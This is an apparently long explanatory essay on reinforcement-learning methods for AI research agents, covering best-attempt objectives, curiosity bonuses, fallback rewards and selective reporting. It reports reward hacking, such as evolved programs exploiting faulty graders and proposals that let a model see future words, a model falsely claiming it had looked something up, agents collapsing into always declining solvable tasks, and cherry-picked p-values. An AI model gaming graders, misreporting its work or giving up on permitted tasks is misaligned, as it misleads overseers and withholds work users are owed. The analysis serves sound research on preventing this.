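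The method would be less reliable on open conjectures, because wrong approvals could easily outnumber the rare correct proofs. The reward for self-criticism could also backfire. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, almost all of the reward would come from the 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw. A model gets that reward more reliably from a crude proof with an obvious error than from an ambitious one with a subtle error. This is an inference from the formula, but a developer could test it by tracking whether the errors in failed proofs become easier to find during training.

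### What experiments would need

A proof contains everything a reader needs to check it, but a report on an experiment does not. If the same method were used for experiments, the grader would also need the code, the logs and the raw data. Its training examples would need expert scores for how well someone ran an experiment, regardless of the result. A sound experiment that finds no effect should get a 1, or the grader would learn to treat disappointing results as faults.

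The second grader could often settle a dispute by running code. If the first grader claims that test examples leaked into the training data, the second can search for duplicates. If the first claims that a gain is noise, the second can repeat the run with new random seeds. In this respect, experiments are easier to check than proofs, where a model can rely only on its own reading.

However, reading a record many times can't reveal what it leaves out. For example, an agent may have run an experiment twenty times and logged only the best run. To detect such omissions, the developer would need complete logs that the agent can't edit, and would have to repeat a random sample of experiments from the beginning.

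Those repetitions could also provide the reward for self-assessment. The agent would state the probability that its result will hold up, and the developer would compare that number with what happened. DeepSeek's formula, $1-|s'-s|$, would need to be changed to $1-(s'-s)^2$. Under the original formula, an agent that thinks its result has a 70% chance of holding up would get the highest expected reward by claiming 100%, whereas squaring the difference makes 70% the best answer.

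## Reward the best attempt instead of the average

Milestones and graded proofs help an agent fail less often. But on an open problem, one excellent attempt is worth more than any number of decent ones, and standard reinforcement learning raises the average reward rather than the reward of the best attempt.

Suppose an agent can propose two kinds of experiment, and any experiment that fails to run scores 0. A safe one runs 90% of the time and then scores 0.50, so it averages 0.45. An ambitious one runs only 30% of the time but then scores 0.60, so it averages 0.18. Training for average reward pushes the agent towards safe experiments, even though about 19 out of 64 ambitious attempts would score higher than any safe one.

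### Training a model to propose experiments

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in real experiments. A language model proposed ways to improve the training program for each of two tasks, and an automated system turned each proposal into code, ran it on GPUs and returned a score. In the post-training task, the program used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and the score was the model's accuracy on validation problems (48.0% for the unmodified program). In the pre-training task, the program trained a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and the score was 1 divided by the model's loss. A proposal that failed to run scored 0.

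Si and colleagues trained the proposer, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with GRPO on groups of 256 proposals for the first task and 128 for the second. On the post-training task, average accuracy rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best accuracy in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend. Both averages are below the unmodified program's 0.48 because proposals that failed to run count as zero. Fewer crashes could therefore explain the whole improvement. If every proposal that ran had scored 0.48, an increase in the share that ran from 53% to 71% would have produced the same rise.

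The proposer also wrote less and less reasoning before its proposals on both tasks. On the pre-training task, its ideas lost their variety, which is known as diversity collapse. Two simple changes, swapping one kind of normalization layer for another and averaging the model's weights over recent checkpoints, made up 51 of the 128 proposals at the start and 119 at the end.

The zeros probably explain both changes. In the first 20 rounds, the proposals with the longest reasoning ran less often than those with the shortest. Si and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which are harder to implement, so the model learned to reason less. But a crash is weak evidence against an idea, because whether a proposal runs also depends on which model writes the code. 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training proposals ran when it wrote the code itself, compared with 42% when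 GPT-5 did.

Si and colleagues tried three remedies, but none brought a clear gain. Showing the model earlier proposals didn't help. A reward for length stopped the reasoning from shrinking but didn't raise the total reward. A penalty for repeating earlier ideas kept the proposals varied but didn't make them much better. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the remedies might still work with more training.

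Si and colleagues got much better ideas in a separate experiment, where they showed models the results of earlier proposals without updating the models' weights. The best proposal reached 69.4% on the post-training task. On the pre-training task, the best cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1. These runs used Claude models and GPT-5 as proposers, so they don't show that this kind of search beats training for the same model.

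### Give the best attempt more weight

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, changed what the training maximizes. Their method, TTT-Discover, keeps training a model on the one problem it is trying to solve. In place of the average reward it uses an entropic objective:

$$J_\beta = \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward of an attempt and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective favors high rewards. For small $\beta$,

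$$\frac{J_\beta}{\beta} \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}(R)$$

so the objective is the average reward plus a bonus for variation. As $\beta$ grows, $J_\beta/\beta$ approaches the highest reward the policy can reach. Differentiating $J_\beta$ gives each attempt its weight in the update:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]} = \mathbb{E}\left[w\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right], \qquad w = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]}$$

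The weights average 1, so $w-1$ can serve as the advantage. TTT-Discover also subtracts a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The figures below leave out this penalty.

Take a group of 64 attempts in which 32 are invalid and score 0, 31 score 0.50, and one scores 0.55:

| Attempt | GRPO advantage | Entropic, $\beta = 50$ | Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid (0) | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
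| Ordinary (0.50) | +0.99 | +0.48 | +0.94 |
| Best (0.55) | +1.19 | +17 | +2.8 |

Under GRPO, the best attempt gets only 20% more than an ordinary one, so the 31 ordinary attempts together get 26 times as much as the best one. With $\beta = 50$, the best attempt gets more than the other 31 combined.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed $\beta$ that worked well across tasks. A large $\beta$ made early training unstable, while a small one made the advantages vanish later, when improvements were tiny. They therefore choose $\beta$ separately for each group, so that the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights is always $\ln 2$. Spreading all the weight evenly over half of the group would give the same divergence.

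Half of the attempts in the example are invalid, and shifting weight away from them uses up nearly the whole allowance, so $\beta$ is about 13 and the best attempt gets +2.8. If the 32 invalid attempts had also scored 0.50, $\beta$ would be about 67, and the best attempt would get about +19 and the ordinary ones −0.3. Adaptive $\beta$ therefore mainly rewards valid attempts while many attempts fail, and shifts to mainly rewarding exceptional attempts once most are valid.

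### Start from earlier solutions

TTT-Discover also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and starts most new attempts from one of them. It picks the solutions $s$ with the highest values of

$$Q(s) + c\,(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best reward of any attempt that started from $s$, or the reward of $s$ itself if there have been none. $P(s)$ is larger for solutions that rank higher in the archive, $n(s)$ counts how often the method has built on $s$ or its descendants, and $T$ is the total number of expansions. $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards in the archive, and $c$ sets how much the method explores. The second term shrinks as $n(s)$ grows, so the method can still choose a solution it has rarely built on. Because $Q(s)$ uses the best reward instead of the average, a starting point can keep a high score even if most attempts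 from it fail.

Each run had 50 training steps. Every step used 8 starting points with 64 attempts each, for a total of 25,600 attempts. The model was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The table compares TTT-Discover with the best human result and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training:

| Problem | Best human | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
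|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| GPU program on an H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
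| Removing noise from blood-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover set new records on the first inequality and the minimum overlap problem. For the second inequality, an earlier AI system had reached 0.9610. On another GPU task, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human. Independent attempts alone also beat the earlier record on the minimum overlap problem, so part of that success came from the model and the number of attempts.

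A run cost around $500, or about two cents per attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 for each attempt at an Erdős conjecture, so this approach is affordable only when attempts are short and a program can score them.

Removing parts of the method on the GPU task showed which ones mattered:

| Training objective | Starting point | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | Earlier solutions | 1,203 |
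| Entropic, $\beta = 2$ | Earlier solutions | 1,484 |
| Average reward | Earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training | Earlier solutions | 2,061 |
| Entropic, adaptive $\beta$ | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| No training | From scratch | 5,352 |

Reusing solutions made the largest difference, and training hardly helped without it. Even with reuse, training for average reward was only slightly better than no training. The entropic objective then cut the runtime by another 40%. These appear to be single runs, but the gaps are large.

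A strong model can also get good results without the training. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent a database of its earlier attempts and let it plan its own search, with no updates to its weights. The agent beat TTT-Discover's results on all eight tasks compared, at $10 or $100 per task. It used GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer than gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison doesn't show what training would add to those models.

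*HarnessTTT* (2026) compares training the model that writes solutions with training a second model that designs the search procedure. On both test tasks, training the second model gave a better final result for the same total number of attempts.

### Pass-or-fail problems gain nothing

TTT-Discover works only on problems with continuous scores, such as a runtime or a numerical bound. If every attempt in a group scores 0, every weight is 1 and every advantage is 0, just as in GRPO. The model would still learn nothing from 615 of the developer's 625 pass-or-fail tasks.

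The ten groups with a success would hardly change either. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so when there are only two possible scores, the ratio between their advantages is fixed, and the entropic objective can only change the size of the update. Under either method, a lone success among 16 attempts gets 15 times the advantage of each failure, with the opposite sign.

Some open problems have a continuous score, because even a slightly better bound is a result. A conjecture that needs a proof usually has no such score. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call sparse and binary rewards the most important direction for future work.

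### A bonus for surprise

Rewarding the best attempt can also reduce variety, because the policy concentrates on whatever currently scores highest and may abandon a weak idea that would have improved with more work. The MATH experiments showed that penalizing wrong answers preserves some variety. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a reward for exploration to TTT-Discover's objective.

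CURIO trains a small network to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each word. The prediction error measures how surprising the change was:

$$e_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \hat\phi_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is an encoding of the actual next state and $\hat\phi_{t+1}$ is the prediction. CURIO rescales the errors over each training round and adds them to the advantage, but only at words that were not the model's first choice. The bonus shrinks as training goes on, and it can be negative when a change was easier to predict than average.

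Feng and colleagues compared CURIO with the same training without the bonus, using Qwen models with 8, 14 and 235 billion parameters and averaging three runs. At every size, CURIO did better on five of six mathematical problems and tied on the sixth, which involved packing circles into a square. Most gains were small. The largest was on a problem about the determinant of a 29 × 29 matrix, where CURIO raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score from 0.785 to 0.928.

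The comparison somewhat favors CURIO, because Feng and colleagues chose the bonus strength for most tasks using earlier results on those same tasks. The strongest bonus they tried did worse than no bonus on some tasks. CURIO's programs were also more varied, but the measure of variety compares only their length, line count and characters, so two programs with the same idea could count as different. CURIO drops groups in which every attempt has the same score, so it offers no way to learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

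### The highest score may be a mistake

The main objection to rewarding the best attempt is that this also rewards the grader's largest errors. Suppose all 25,600 attempts have a true score of 0.50, and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. The average measured score will still be about 0.50, but the highest will be about 0.54. The entropic objective gives this lucky attempt the most weight, and the archive may then supply it as a starting point. Measuring it again would show that the score was due to noise, but a false positive caused by a fault in the grader would score just as well the second time.

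*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that search without training has the same weakness, because it also selects solutions by their scores. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a long text a language model should keep in memory. Two of the evolved programs kept everything, because the grader never checked how much they had kept. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reports that the system created a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

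A stronger search may find larger errors in the grader. On a signal-processing task with a faulty grader, AgentDiscover scored 0.926, the highest of five systems. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues fixed the grader, AgentDiscover still ranked first, but its score fell to 0.795, the largest drop of the five.

The checks in these studies differ in strength. TTT-Discover gave zero to any mathematical construction that broke the rules, and anyone can recompute a bound from the published construction. To choose the H100 GPU program, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the 20 fastest candidates three more times and submitted the one with the best average time to the official competition. They submitted the AtCoder programs to the contest's private tests.

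The check on the noise-removal program was weaker. Training used pancreas data, and results were reported on two other datasets, which guards against a program that works on only one. But a biologist who reviewed the program warned that a better score may not lead to new biological insight. CURIO used the same datasets and chose its final program by the score on the pancreas data alone. It also ran every program without access to files or the network.

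Si and colleagues kept the scoring code where the executor could not change it. During early development, several proposals changed the model so that it could see future words, which makes predicting them trivial. In the final test, the model therefore predicts one word at a time. The researchers did not test whether the best ideas work on other datasets or at larger scales, so the 69.4% may partly reflect choosing the highest of 500 scores on the same validation problems.

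Reusing solutions makes early checks more important, because many later attempts can build on one false record. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. If the second agent judges that a candidate exploits the grader, the system won't use that candidate as a starting point.

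### One discovery or a general research agent

In TTT-Discover, the trained model is only a means of finding a solution. It can fail in 25,599 of 25,600 attempts and forget everything unrelated to the problem, as long as one attempt sets a verified record. A general research agent, however, has to work on problems it has never seen, for people who may run it only once. *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), for example, judges a 9-billion-parameter agent by its success rates across many families of simulated discovery tasks, and also by whether fewer runs end with an invalid action.

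Lee, Kim and colleagues trained models for this broader purpose in *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026). They ran a search with a large Qwen model on 371 optimization tasks and recorded about 157,000 steps, each of which turned one solution into another. They then trained smaller models to imitate steps that improved the score. On 22 new tasks, the trained models did 10.22% better on average than the same models without this training.

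Only 39% of the recorded steps improved the solution. When Lee and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on all the steps, including those that made the solution worse, the trained model did worse than the untrained one on all three test problems. This fits the earlier evidence on imitation, because a single step that makes a solution worse contains little worth copying, while a long failed attempt can contain good work.

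The two kinds of training also work in sequence. On the minimum overlap problem, a model that had first practised on many tasks found a better solution during single-problem training than the same model did without that practice. A developer could therefore train one agent for reliable work across many problems, then train a temporary copy for the best attempt on each problem that has a continuous score. The copy's solution is worth keeping if it passes an independent check, but its weights should not go back into the general agent, because they may contain tricks that worked only on one grader.

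## Teach the agent when to stop without teaching it to give up

A general research agent will fail at most open problems, so it needs to know when to stop and admit failure. An agent that never stops uses up its budget or submits a guess, while one that stops too readily abandons problems it could have solved. Psychologists have studied giving up too readily since the 1960s under the name learned helplessness, and the two who proposed the original explanation have since reversed it.

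### Dogs that could not end a shock

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave electric shocks to two groups of dogs in harnesses. Dogs in the first group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was "yoked" to a partner in the first, so its shocks began and ended with its partner's, whatever it did. A third group received no shocks. All the dogs later went into a box where they could end a shock by jumping over a low barrier. The dogs that had been able to end the shocks learned to jump as well as those that had never been shocked, but most of the yoked dogs did not learn.

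The first two groups had received identical shocks, so the difference had to come from control. An animal has control if its actions change the probability that the shock will end. Seligman and Maier proposed that the yoked dogs learned that their actions made no difference, expected this to stay true, and so stopped trying. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found a similar effect in people. Insoluble problems could also produce it, and that version is the closest to a research agent's training.

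Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, explain why they now hold nearly the opposite view. Prolonged shock by itself activates serotonin neurons in the brainstem, which make an animal passive. If the animal can end the shock, its prefrontal cortex detects this and damps the response. Activating the same neurons in rats without any shock produced the same passivity. An animal can therefore become helpless without learning to, and learning that it has control protects it later. The revised account also fits the early finding that dogs could still escape in the box after inescapable shocks if they had learned to do so first.

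The two accounts suggest different ways to train an agent. The developer should limit the agent's exposure to uncontrollable failure if that is what causes the damage, but should make sure the agent has some experience of control if that is what protects it. Language models have no brainstem, so this question needs to be tested on them directly.

### Two copies of one language model

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) repeated the yoked design with paired copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Unlike two dogs, the copies in each pair start out identical.

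Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy in each pair had control, receiving a reward 90% of the time if it chose B and then A, and 10% of the time otherwise. The other, yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose. Choosing B first also carried a small penalty, which stood for the effort of pressing the panel. The yoked copies learned to avoid this penalty, much as the yoked dogs pressed less. They chose A twice in 2,369 of 4,096 games, compared with 23 for the copies with control.

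After 64 training updates, Schulz kept only the weights and trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer symbols. Each of the four possible sequences was the target in a separate run. The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. On average, their expected reward rose 4.02 percentage points more than that of the other copies, with each copy measured from its own starting level. They also learned faster on two sequences that the first game had never favored, although they started slightly behind on both. Both copies reached the same level after 16 updates, so control sped up learning but did not change the final result.

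To find out whether having control had helped or lacking it had hurt, Schulz ran pairs from eight other starting models and added reference copies that did no reward learning in the first game. The copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies, and the yoked copies gained 0.56 points more (95% confidence interval −0.22 to 1.50). If uncontrollable rewards had done serious damage, the yoked copies would have gained much less than the reference copies. So the advantage of the copies with control over the yoked copies came mostly from the benefit of control, as the revised account of the dog experiments would suggest.

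However, much of this benefit could have come from practice. The copies with control gave the rewarded answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, so they practiced something consistent while their twins did not. When Schulz trained further copies to imitate those answers without the individual rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, nearly as much as the copies with control had.

A second experiment removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both copies in a pair trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards, but one copy's rewards always followed the answer B and then A, while the other's followed answers chosen at random. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.67 points on average. This experiment had no reference copies, so it doesn't show whether the consistent rewards helped or the random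 ones did harm. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards have to depend on the answers, or whether any training that pushes consistently in one direction would have the same effect.

The experiment was very different from research. The models were small, the game had four possible outcomes, and the copies knew the rewarded answer before the experiment began. Schulz measured how fast the copies learned, not whether they gave up. The yoked copies received as many rewards as their twins, whereas a research agent receives almost none. The reference copies are more like an agent that always fails, because GRPO doesn't update on an all-fail group either. By that comparison, the 615 all-fail groups would do the agent little harm but also give it none of the benefit of control. The yoked copies are more like an agent whose verifier's verdicts are unrelated to its work.

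The experiment is a modest reason for a developer to include some tasks on which the agent's choices change the result, but it is no evidence that failure alone makes a language model stop trying.

### When stopping pays as much as trying

The reward is a more direct cause of giving up. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards an attempt with 1 for success, 0 for an error and $c$ for a fallback, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. A fallback is a safe alternative to finishing the task, such as answering "I don't know" or undoing changes to a database.

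A fallback reward discourages guessing. An agent with a candidate answer earns more by submitting it only if the chance that it is right is greater than $c$. With $c = 0.4$, the agent should submit an answer it thinks is 60% likely to be right and hold back one it thinks is 10% likely. Without a fallback reward, even a 1% guess is worth submitting.

But the same reward also affects whether the agent starts work at all. In the running example, the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If it stops at once, it earns 0.4. If it tries, and truthfully reports failure whenever it fails, it earns on average

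$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.4 = 0.4006$$

The whole benefit of trying is 0.0006 per attempt, or $p(1-c)$ for a success rate of $p$. A penalty for long answers or computing time could easily cancel it, and so could honest mistakes. Over 10,000 attempts, ten successes earn an extra 0.6 each, for a total of 6. If the agent wrongly believes it has succeeded in 15 other attempts, it loses 0.4 each time, which cancels the entire gain.

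Lowering $c$ doesn't solve this, because the benefit of trying can never exceed $p$. But on a task the agent solves half the time, trying earns 0.7 and stopping earns 0.4. The same fallback reward can therefore work well on ordinary tasks and fail on open problems.

### How training collapses into always stopping

Ordinary training can teach an agent to give up even on tasks well within its ability. Arora and colleagues tested this in mazes that all had a route to the goal. A small neural network could try to reach the goal or walk along a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error.

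With $c = 0.4$, GRPO took only a few updates to produce a policy that always went to the safe square. RLOO, a similar method that does not divide by the standard deviation, did the same. The network at first reached the goal about one time in five, so trying for the goal earned around 0.2, while the safe square earned 0.4. Training shifted the policy towards the safe square before it had learned to solve mazes, and it then made too few attempts at the goal to learn from.

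Other values of $c$ did not work much better with RLOO. At 0.1, the agent stopped using the safe square. At 0.2, it sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving. At every tested value from 0.3 up, it always fell back on the safe square. A bonus for randomness didn't prevent the collapse.

Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. Ordinary training maximizes the expected reward, $p_S + c\,p_F$. Arora and colleagues' method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

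$$J = (1-c)\ln p_S + c\ln(1-p_E)$$

The first term falls without limit as the probability of success approaches zero, and the second does so as the probability of error approaches one. The logarithm matters because the gradient of $\ln p_S$ is the gradient of $p_S$ divided by $p_S$. Suppose the policy falls back 99.8% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time, and makes an error 0.1% of the time. In a simple softmax model with one logit per outcome and $c = 0.4$, the gradient on the success logit is about 0.0006 under expected reward and about 0.6 under the logarithmic objective, a thousand times larger.

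The algorithm estimates these probabilities from a group of attempts. It divides $1-c$ equally among the successes and $c$ equally among all attempts that were not errors, then subtracts the group average. The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups of 16 attempts with $c = 0.4$, leaving out a smoothing constant that the algorithm adds to the denominators. The ordinary advantage is the reward minus the group average.

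| Group | Outcome | Ordinary advantage | GracefulRL advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 fallbacks, 8 errors | Fallback | +0.20 | +0.025 |
| | Error | −0.20 | −0.025 |
| 1 success, 8 fallbacks, 7 errors | Success | +0.74 | +0.58 |
| | Fallback | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| | Error | −0.26 | −0.06 |

Ordinary training reinforces fallbacks even in the group that contains a success. GracefulRL makes them slightly less likely in that group, and it reinforces them much less than ordinary training does in the group without a success.

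That may still not be enough for the research agent. A group without a success gives no push towards success under either method, and the running example has about 61 such groups for each group with one. If all 61 looked like the first group in the table, their fallback advantages would add up to about 12, compared with 0.58 for the one success. Under ordinary training, the figures would be about 98 and 0.74. GracefulRL would therefore improve the balance by a factor of about six, but the push to fall back would still be far stronger than the push towards success.

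The proof that the gradient doesn't vanish assumes exact probabilities, so it doesn't cover this case. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, GracefulRL itself collapsed to always falling back when groups had 16 or 32 attempts, but it still succeeded sometimes when groups had 64. At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, about 94% of groups of 64 would contain no success.

### Mathematics and Minesweeper

GracefulRL worked much better on tasks that the models could sometimes solve. Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with five levels of caution. Each prompt ended with a sentence such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing", and the value of $c$ in training matched the sentence. On AIME problems, errors fell from 79.1% at the boldest setting ($c = 0$) to 8.9% at the most cautious ($c = 0.8$), while success fell by 3.1 percentage points, or about one correct answer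 lost for every 23 errors avoided.

That is an excellent tradeoff for most users, but it looks less good for research, where correct answers are scarce. The bold setting made errors on 79.1% of the problems, so it solved at most 20.9% of them, and the cautious setting therefore lost at least 15% of the correct answers.

Even so, the model was not too cautious on the whole. At $c = 0.8$ it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right, but at most two-thirds of the answers it still gave were correct. It guessed on some problems and stopped too early on others, including one about an urn in which drawing exactly four red marbles out of seven is as likely as drawing exactly five. With $r$ red and $b$ blue marbles, the model derived $(r-4)(b-2) = 5/3$, found that no whole numbers satisfy this, and answered that it didn't know without finding its mistake. The correct equation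 is $5(b-2) = 3(r-4)$, and the answer follows in a few lines.

On mathematics, ordinary training taught models to decline either too often or too rarely. With RLOO and $c = 0.4$, a 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up declining every training problem. Arora and colleagues also tried an RLOO variant that kept the fallback reward below the model's current success rate. With this variant, the 4-billion-parameter model fell back on about 30% of attempts for a time, but later almost never did.

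In Minesweeper, the agent uncovers cells on a grid and loses if it hits a mine. It succeeds by uncovering every safe cell within 12 turns, and running out of turns without hitting a mine counts as a fallback. These were the results on 500 new puzzles, all of which a player could solve without guessing:

| Training | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
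| GracefulRL, $c = 0.25$ | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.5$ | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL, $c = 0.75$ | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO, $c = 0.5$ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A moderate fallback reward raised success and reduced errors. The agent rewarded only for success made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move could no longer earn anything but a gamble might. Arora and colleagues suggest that playing safe also leads to positions from which the agent can still win. An experiment is similar if one careless step can ruin everything that follows.

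The last row shows why an error rate means little by itself. An agent that always gives up makes no errors at all.

Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long-running agents, and their mathematics model could fall back by writing a single phrase. It is still unknown whether the method can train an agent to work for hours and then stop at the right moment.

### Pay for a truthful report after real work

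The arithmetic of the running example suggests a change to the reward. The developer can pay $c$ only for a truthful report that follows real work, and nothing for declining the task:

| What the agent does | Any fallback pays | Only a report after real work pays |
|---|---|---|
| Declines at once | 0.4 | 0 |
| Works, then truthfully reports failure | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Works, then wrongly claims success | 0 | 0 |
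| Solves the problem | 1 | 1 |

Trying and reporting truthfully still earns 0.4006 on average, but declining now earns nothing. If all 16 attempts in a group end in an acceptable report, their rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. If one of them solves the problem instead, it gets the full advantage of +3.87, and if one makes a false claim, it gets −3.87.

None of these experiments tested such a reward. The hard part is deciding what counts as real work. The developer could require the report to list the approaches the agent tried and where each one failed, then check this list against the logs of what it ran, because the agent's own account is not enough. In one of the published mathematics examples, the model wrote that it had found a rule "upon researching", although it had not looked anything up.

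This reward should also be a fixed amount. An agent that got more reward for each extra experiment would learn to run useless ones, as the agent that edited movie trailers learned to keep checking clips. With a fixed reward, the agent may instead learn to do the least work that qualifies. That is still better than doing nothing, but the developer has to keep checking what that minimum work is. Rewards for accurate self-grading have a similar weakness, because a poor attempt is easy to grade honestly.

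An agent that shows a hypothesis to be false has answered the question, so it should earn the full reward. If a valid negative result counted as a fallback, the agent would earn as much for saying that it couldn't test the hypothesis.

The best value of $c$ depends on how much harm an error does. If Lean checks every proof, a wrong submission wastes only a little computing time, so the developer has little reason to reward the agent for withholding it. If the agent reports an experiment that nobody will repeat, a false claim can mislead people for years, so a higher $c$ makes sense. The developer could also leave out the fallback reward at first and introduce it once the agent succeeds fairly often.

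### Measure effort on tasks the agent can solve

A developer can't detect premature stopping from the success rate on open problems. If stopping early cut successes from ten to five in 10,000 attempts, chance could easily explain the difference. On tasks that the agent normally solves half the time, the same proportional drop would cut successes from 200 to about 100 in 400 attempts, which would be obvious.

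The developer should therefore keep a separate set of solvable tasks, including hard ones, and never train on it. For each version of the agent, they can record how often it succeeds, how often it stops without an answer, how much of its budget it has used by then, and how many different approaches it has tried. The number of approaches matters because an agent can keep working while drifting towards safe ideas.

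A stronger test is to resume the attempts in which the agent stopped early. The developer removes the option to fall back, lets the agent use the rest of its budget, and measures the share of these attempts that succeed. That share estimates how often the agent stopped too soon. If the model was trained with several levels of caution, the developer can run a simpler test by comparing results on the same tasks at the boldest and most cautious settings. On AIME, that comparison gives the 3.1-point loss.

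The length of failed attempts is a useful warning sign, but an ambiguous one. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, describe a method that trains an agent's turns in reverse order, starting from the last. In one test, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to look up and change records in a simulated airline database:

| Measure | Step 10 | Step 40 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 15.63% | 56.25% | 40.63% |
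| Turns in failed attempts | 13.30 | 5.50 | 2.84 |
| Turns in successful attempts | 4.40 | 2.06 | 1.92 |
| Attempts that never reached an end | 37.50% | 3.13% | 0% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 7.34 | 1.84 | 0.94 |

Failed attempts shrank from 13.30 turns to 2.84. Up to step 40, this looks like progress, because the agent stalled far less often, successful attempts also became shorter, and the success rate more than tripled.

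In the last ten steps, the success rate fell and failed attempts became shorter by almost half, while the length of successful ones barely changed. Li and colleagues note that later failures increasingly ended quickly and wrongly, and suggest that the agent had over-optimized on only 30 training tasks. The success rates appear to come from 32 attempts per step, so the fall could be chance. The data also don't show whether the agent gave up or was confidently wrong. To find out, a developer would have to read the final messages and resume some of the failed attempts.

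### "Too hard" is a temporary label

Developers could also label the tasks that always fail as too hard and train the agent to decline them. GracefulRL doesn't need these labels because it learns from the results of the current policy. But any agent that has learned to decline certain problems may keep declining them after it gets better tools, a larger budget or a stronger base model.

A label of "too hard" can quickly go out of date. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test of 68 Erdős conjectures, four models resolved none, but GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts. A developer who relied on those four models would have labelled all 68 too hard.

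A label should therefore name the model, tools and budget used in the failed attempts, and the developer should retest a sample of the labelled problems whenever one of these changes. The agent should be just as specific in its report. It should write "I did not find a proof with these methods and this budget" rather than "this problem is too hard", because only the first is sure to remain true if someone else finds a proof.

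## Keep every failure in the record

An agent can describe one experiment truthfully and still mislead if it ran many others and left them out. Suppose it tests 20 ideas, none of which has any effect, and counts a p-value of 0.05 or less as a finding. Each test then has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

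The smallest of the 20 p-values is 1/21 on average, just below the threshold. The agent could truthfully report that accuracy was higher with idea 14 (p = 0.04), but the report would mislead readers by omitting the other 19 tests.

### How selective reporting enters training

Suppose the developer's 10,000 attempts are all experiments of this kind, and the verifier accepts any p-value up to 0.05. About 500 of the 9,990 attempts without a real effect will pass by chance. A developer who trains only on the reported successes will be using about 500 false findings and at most ten true ones.

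The agent could also learn to produce more false positives, just as it could learn to search subgroups for a significant gap. Testing a useless idea once earns the reward 5% of the time, while testing it 20 times and reporting the best result earns it 64% of the time. None of the studies below trained an agent this way.

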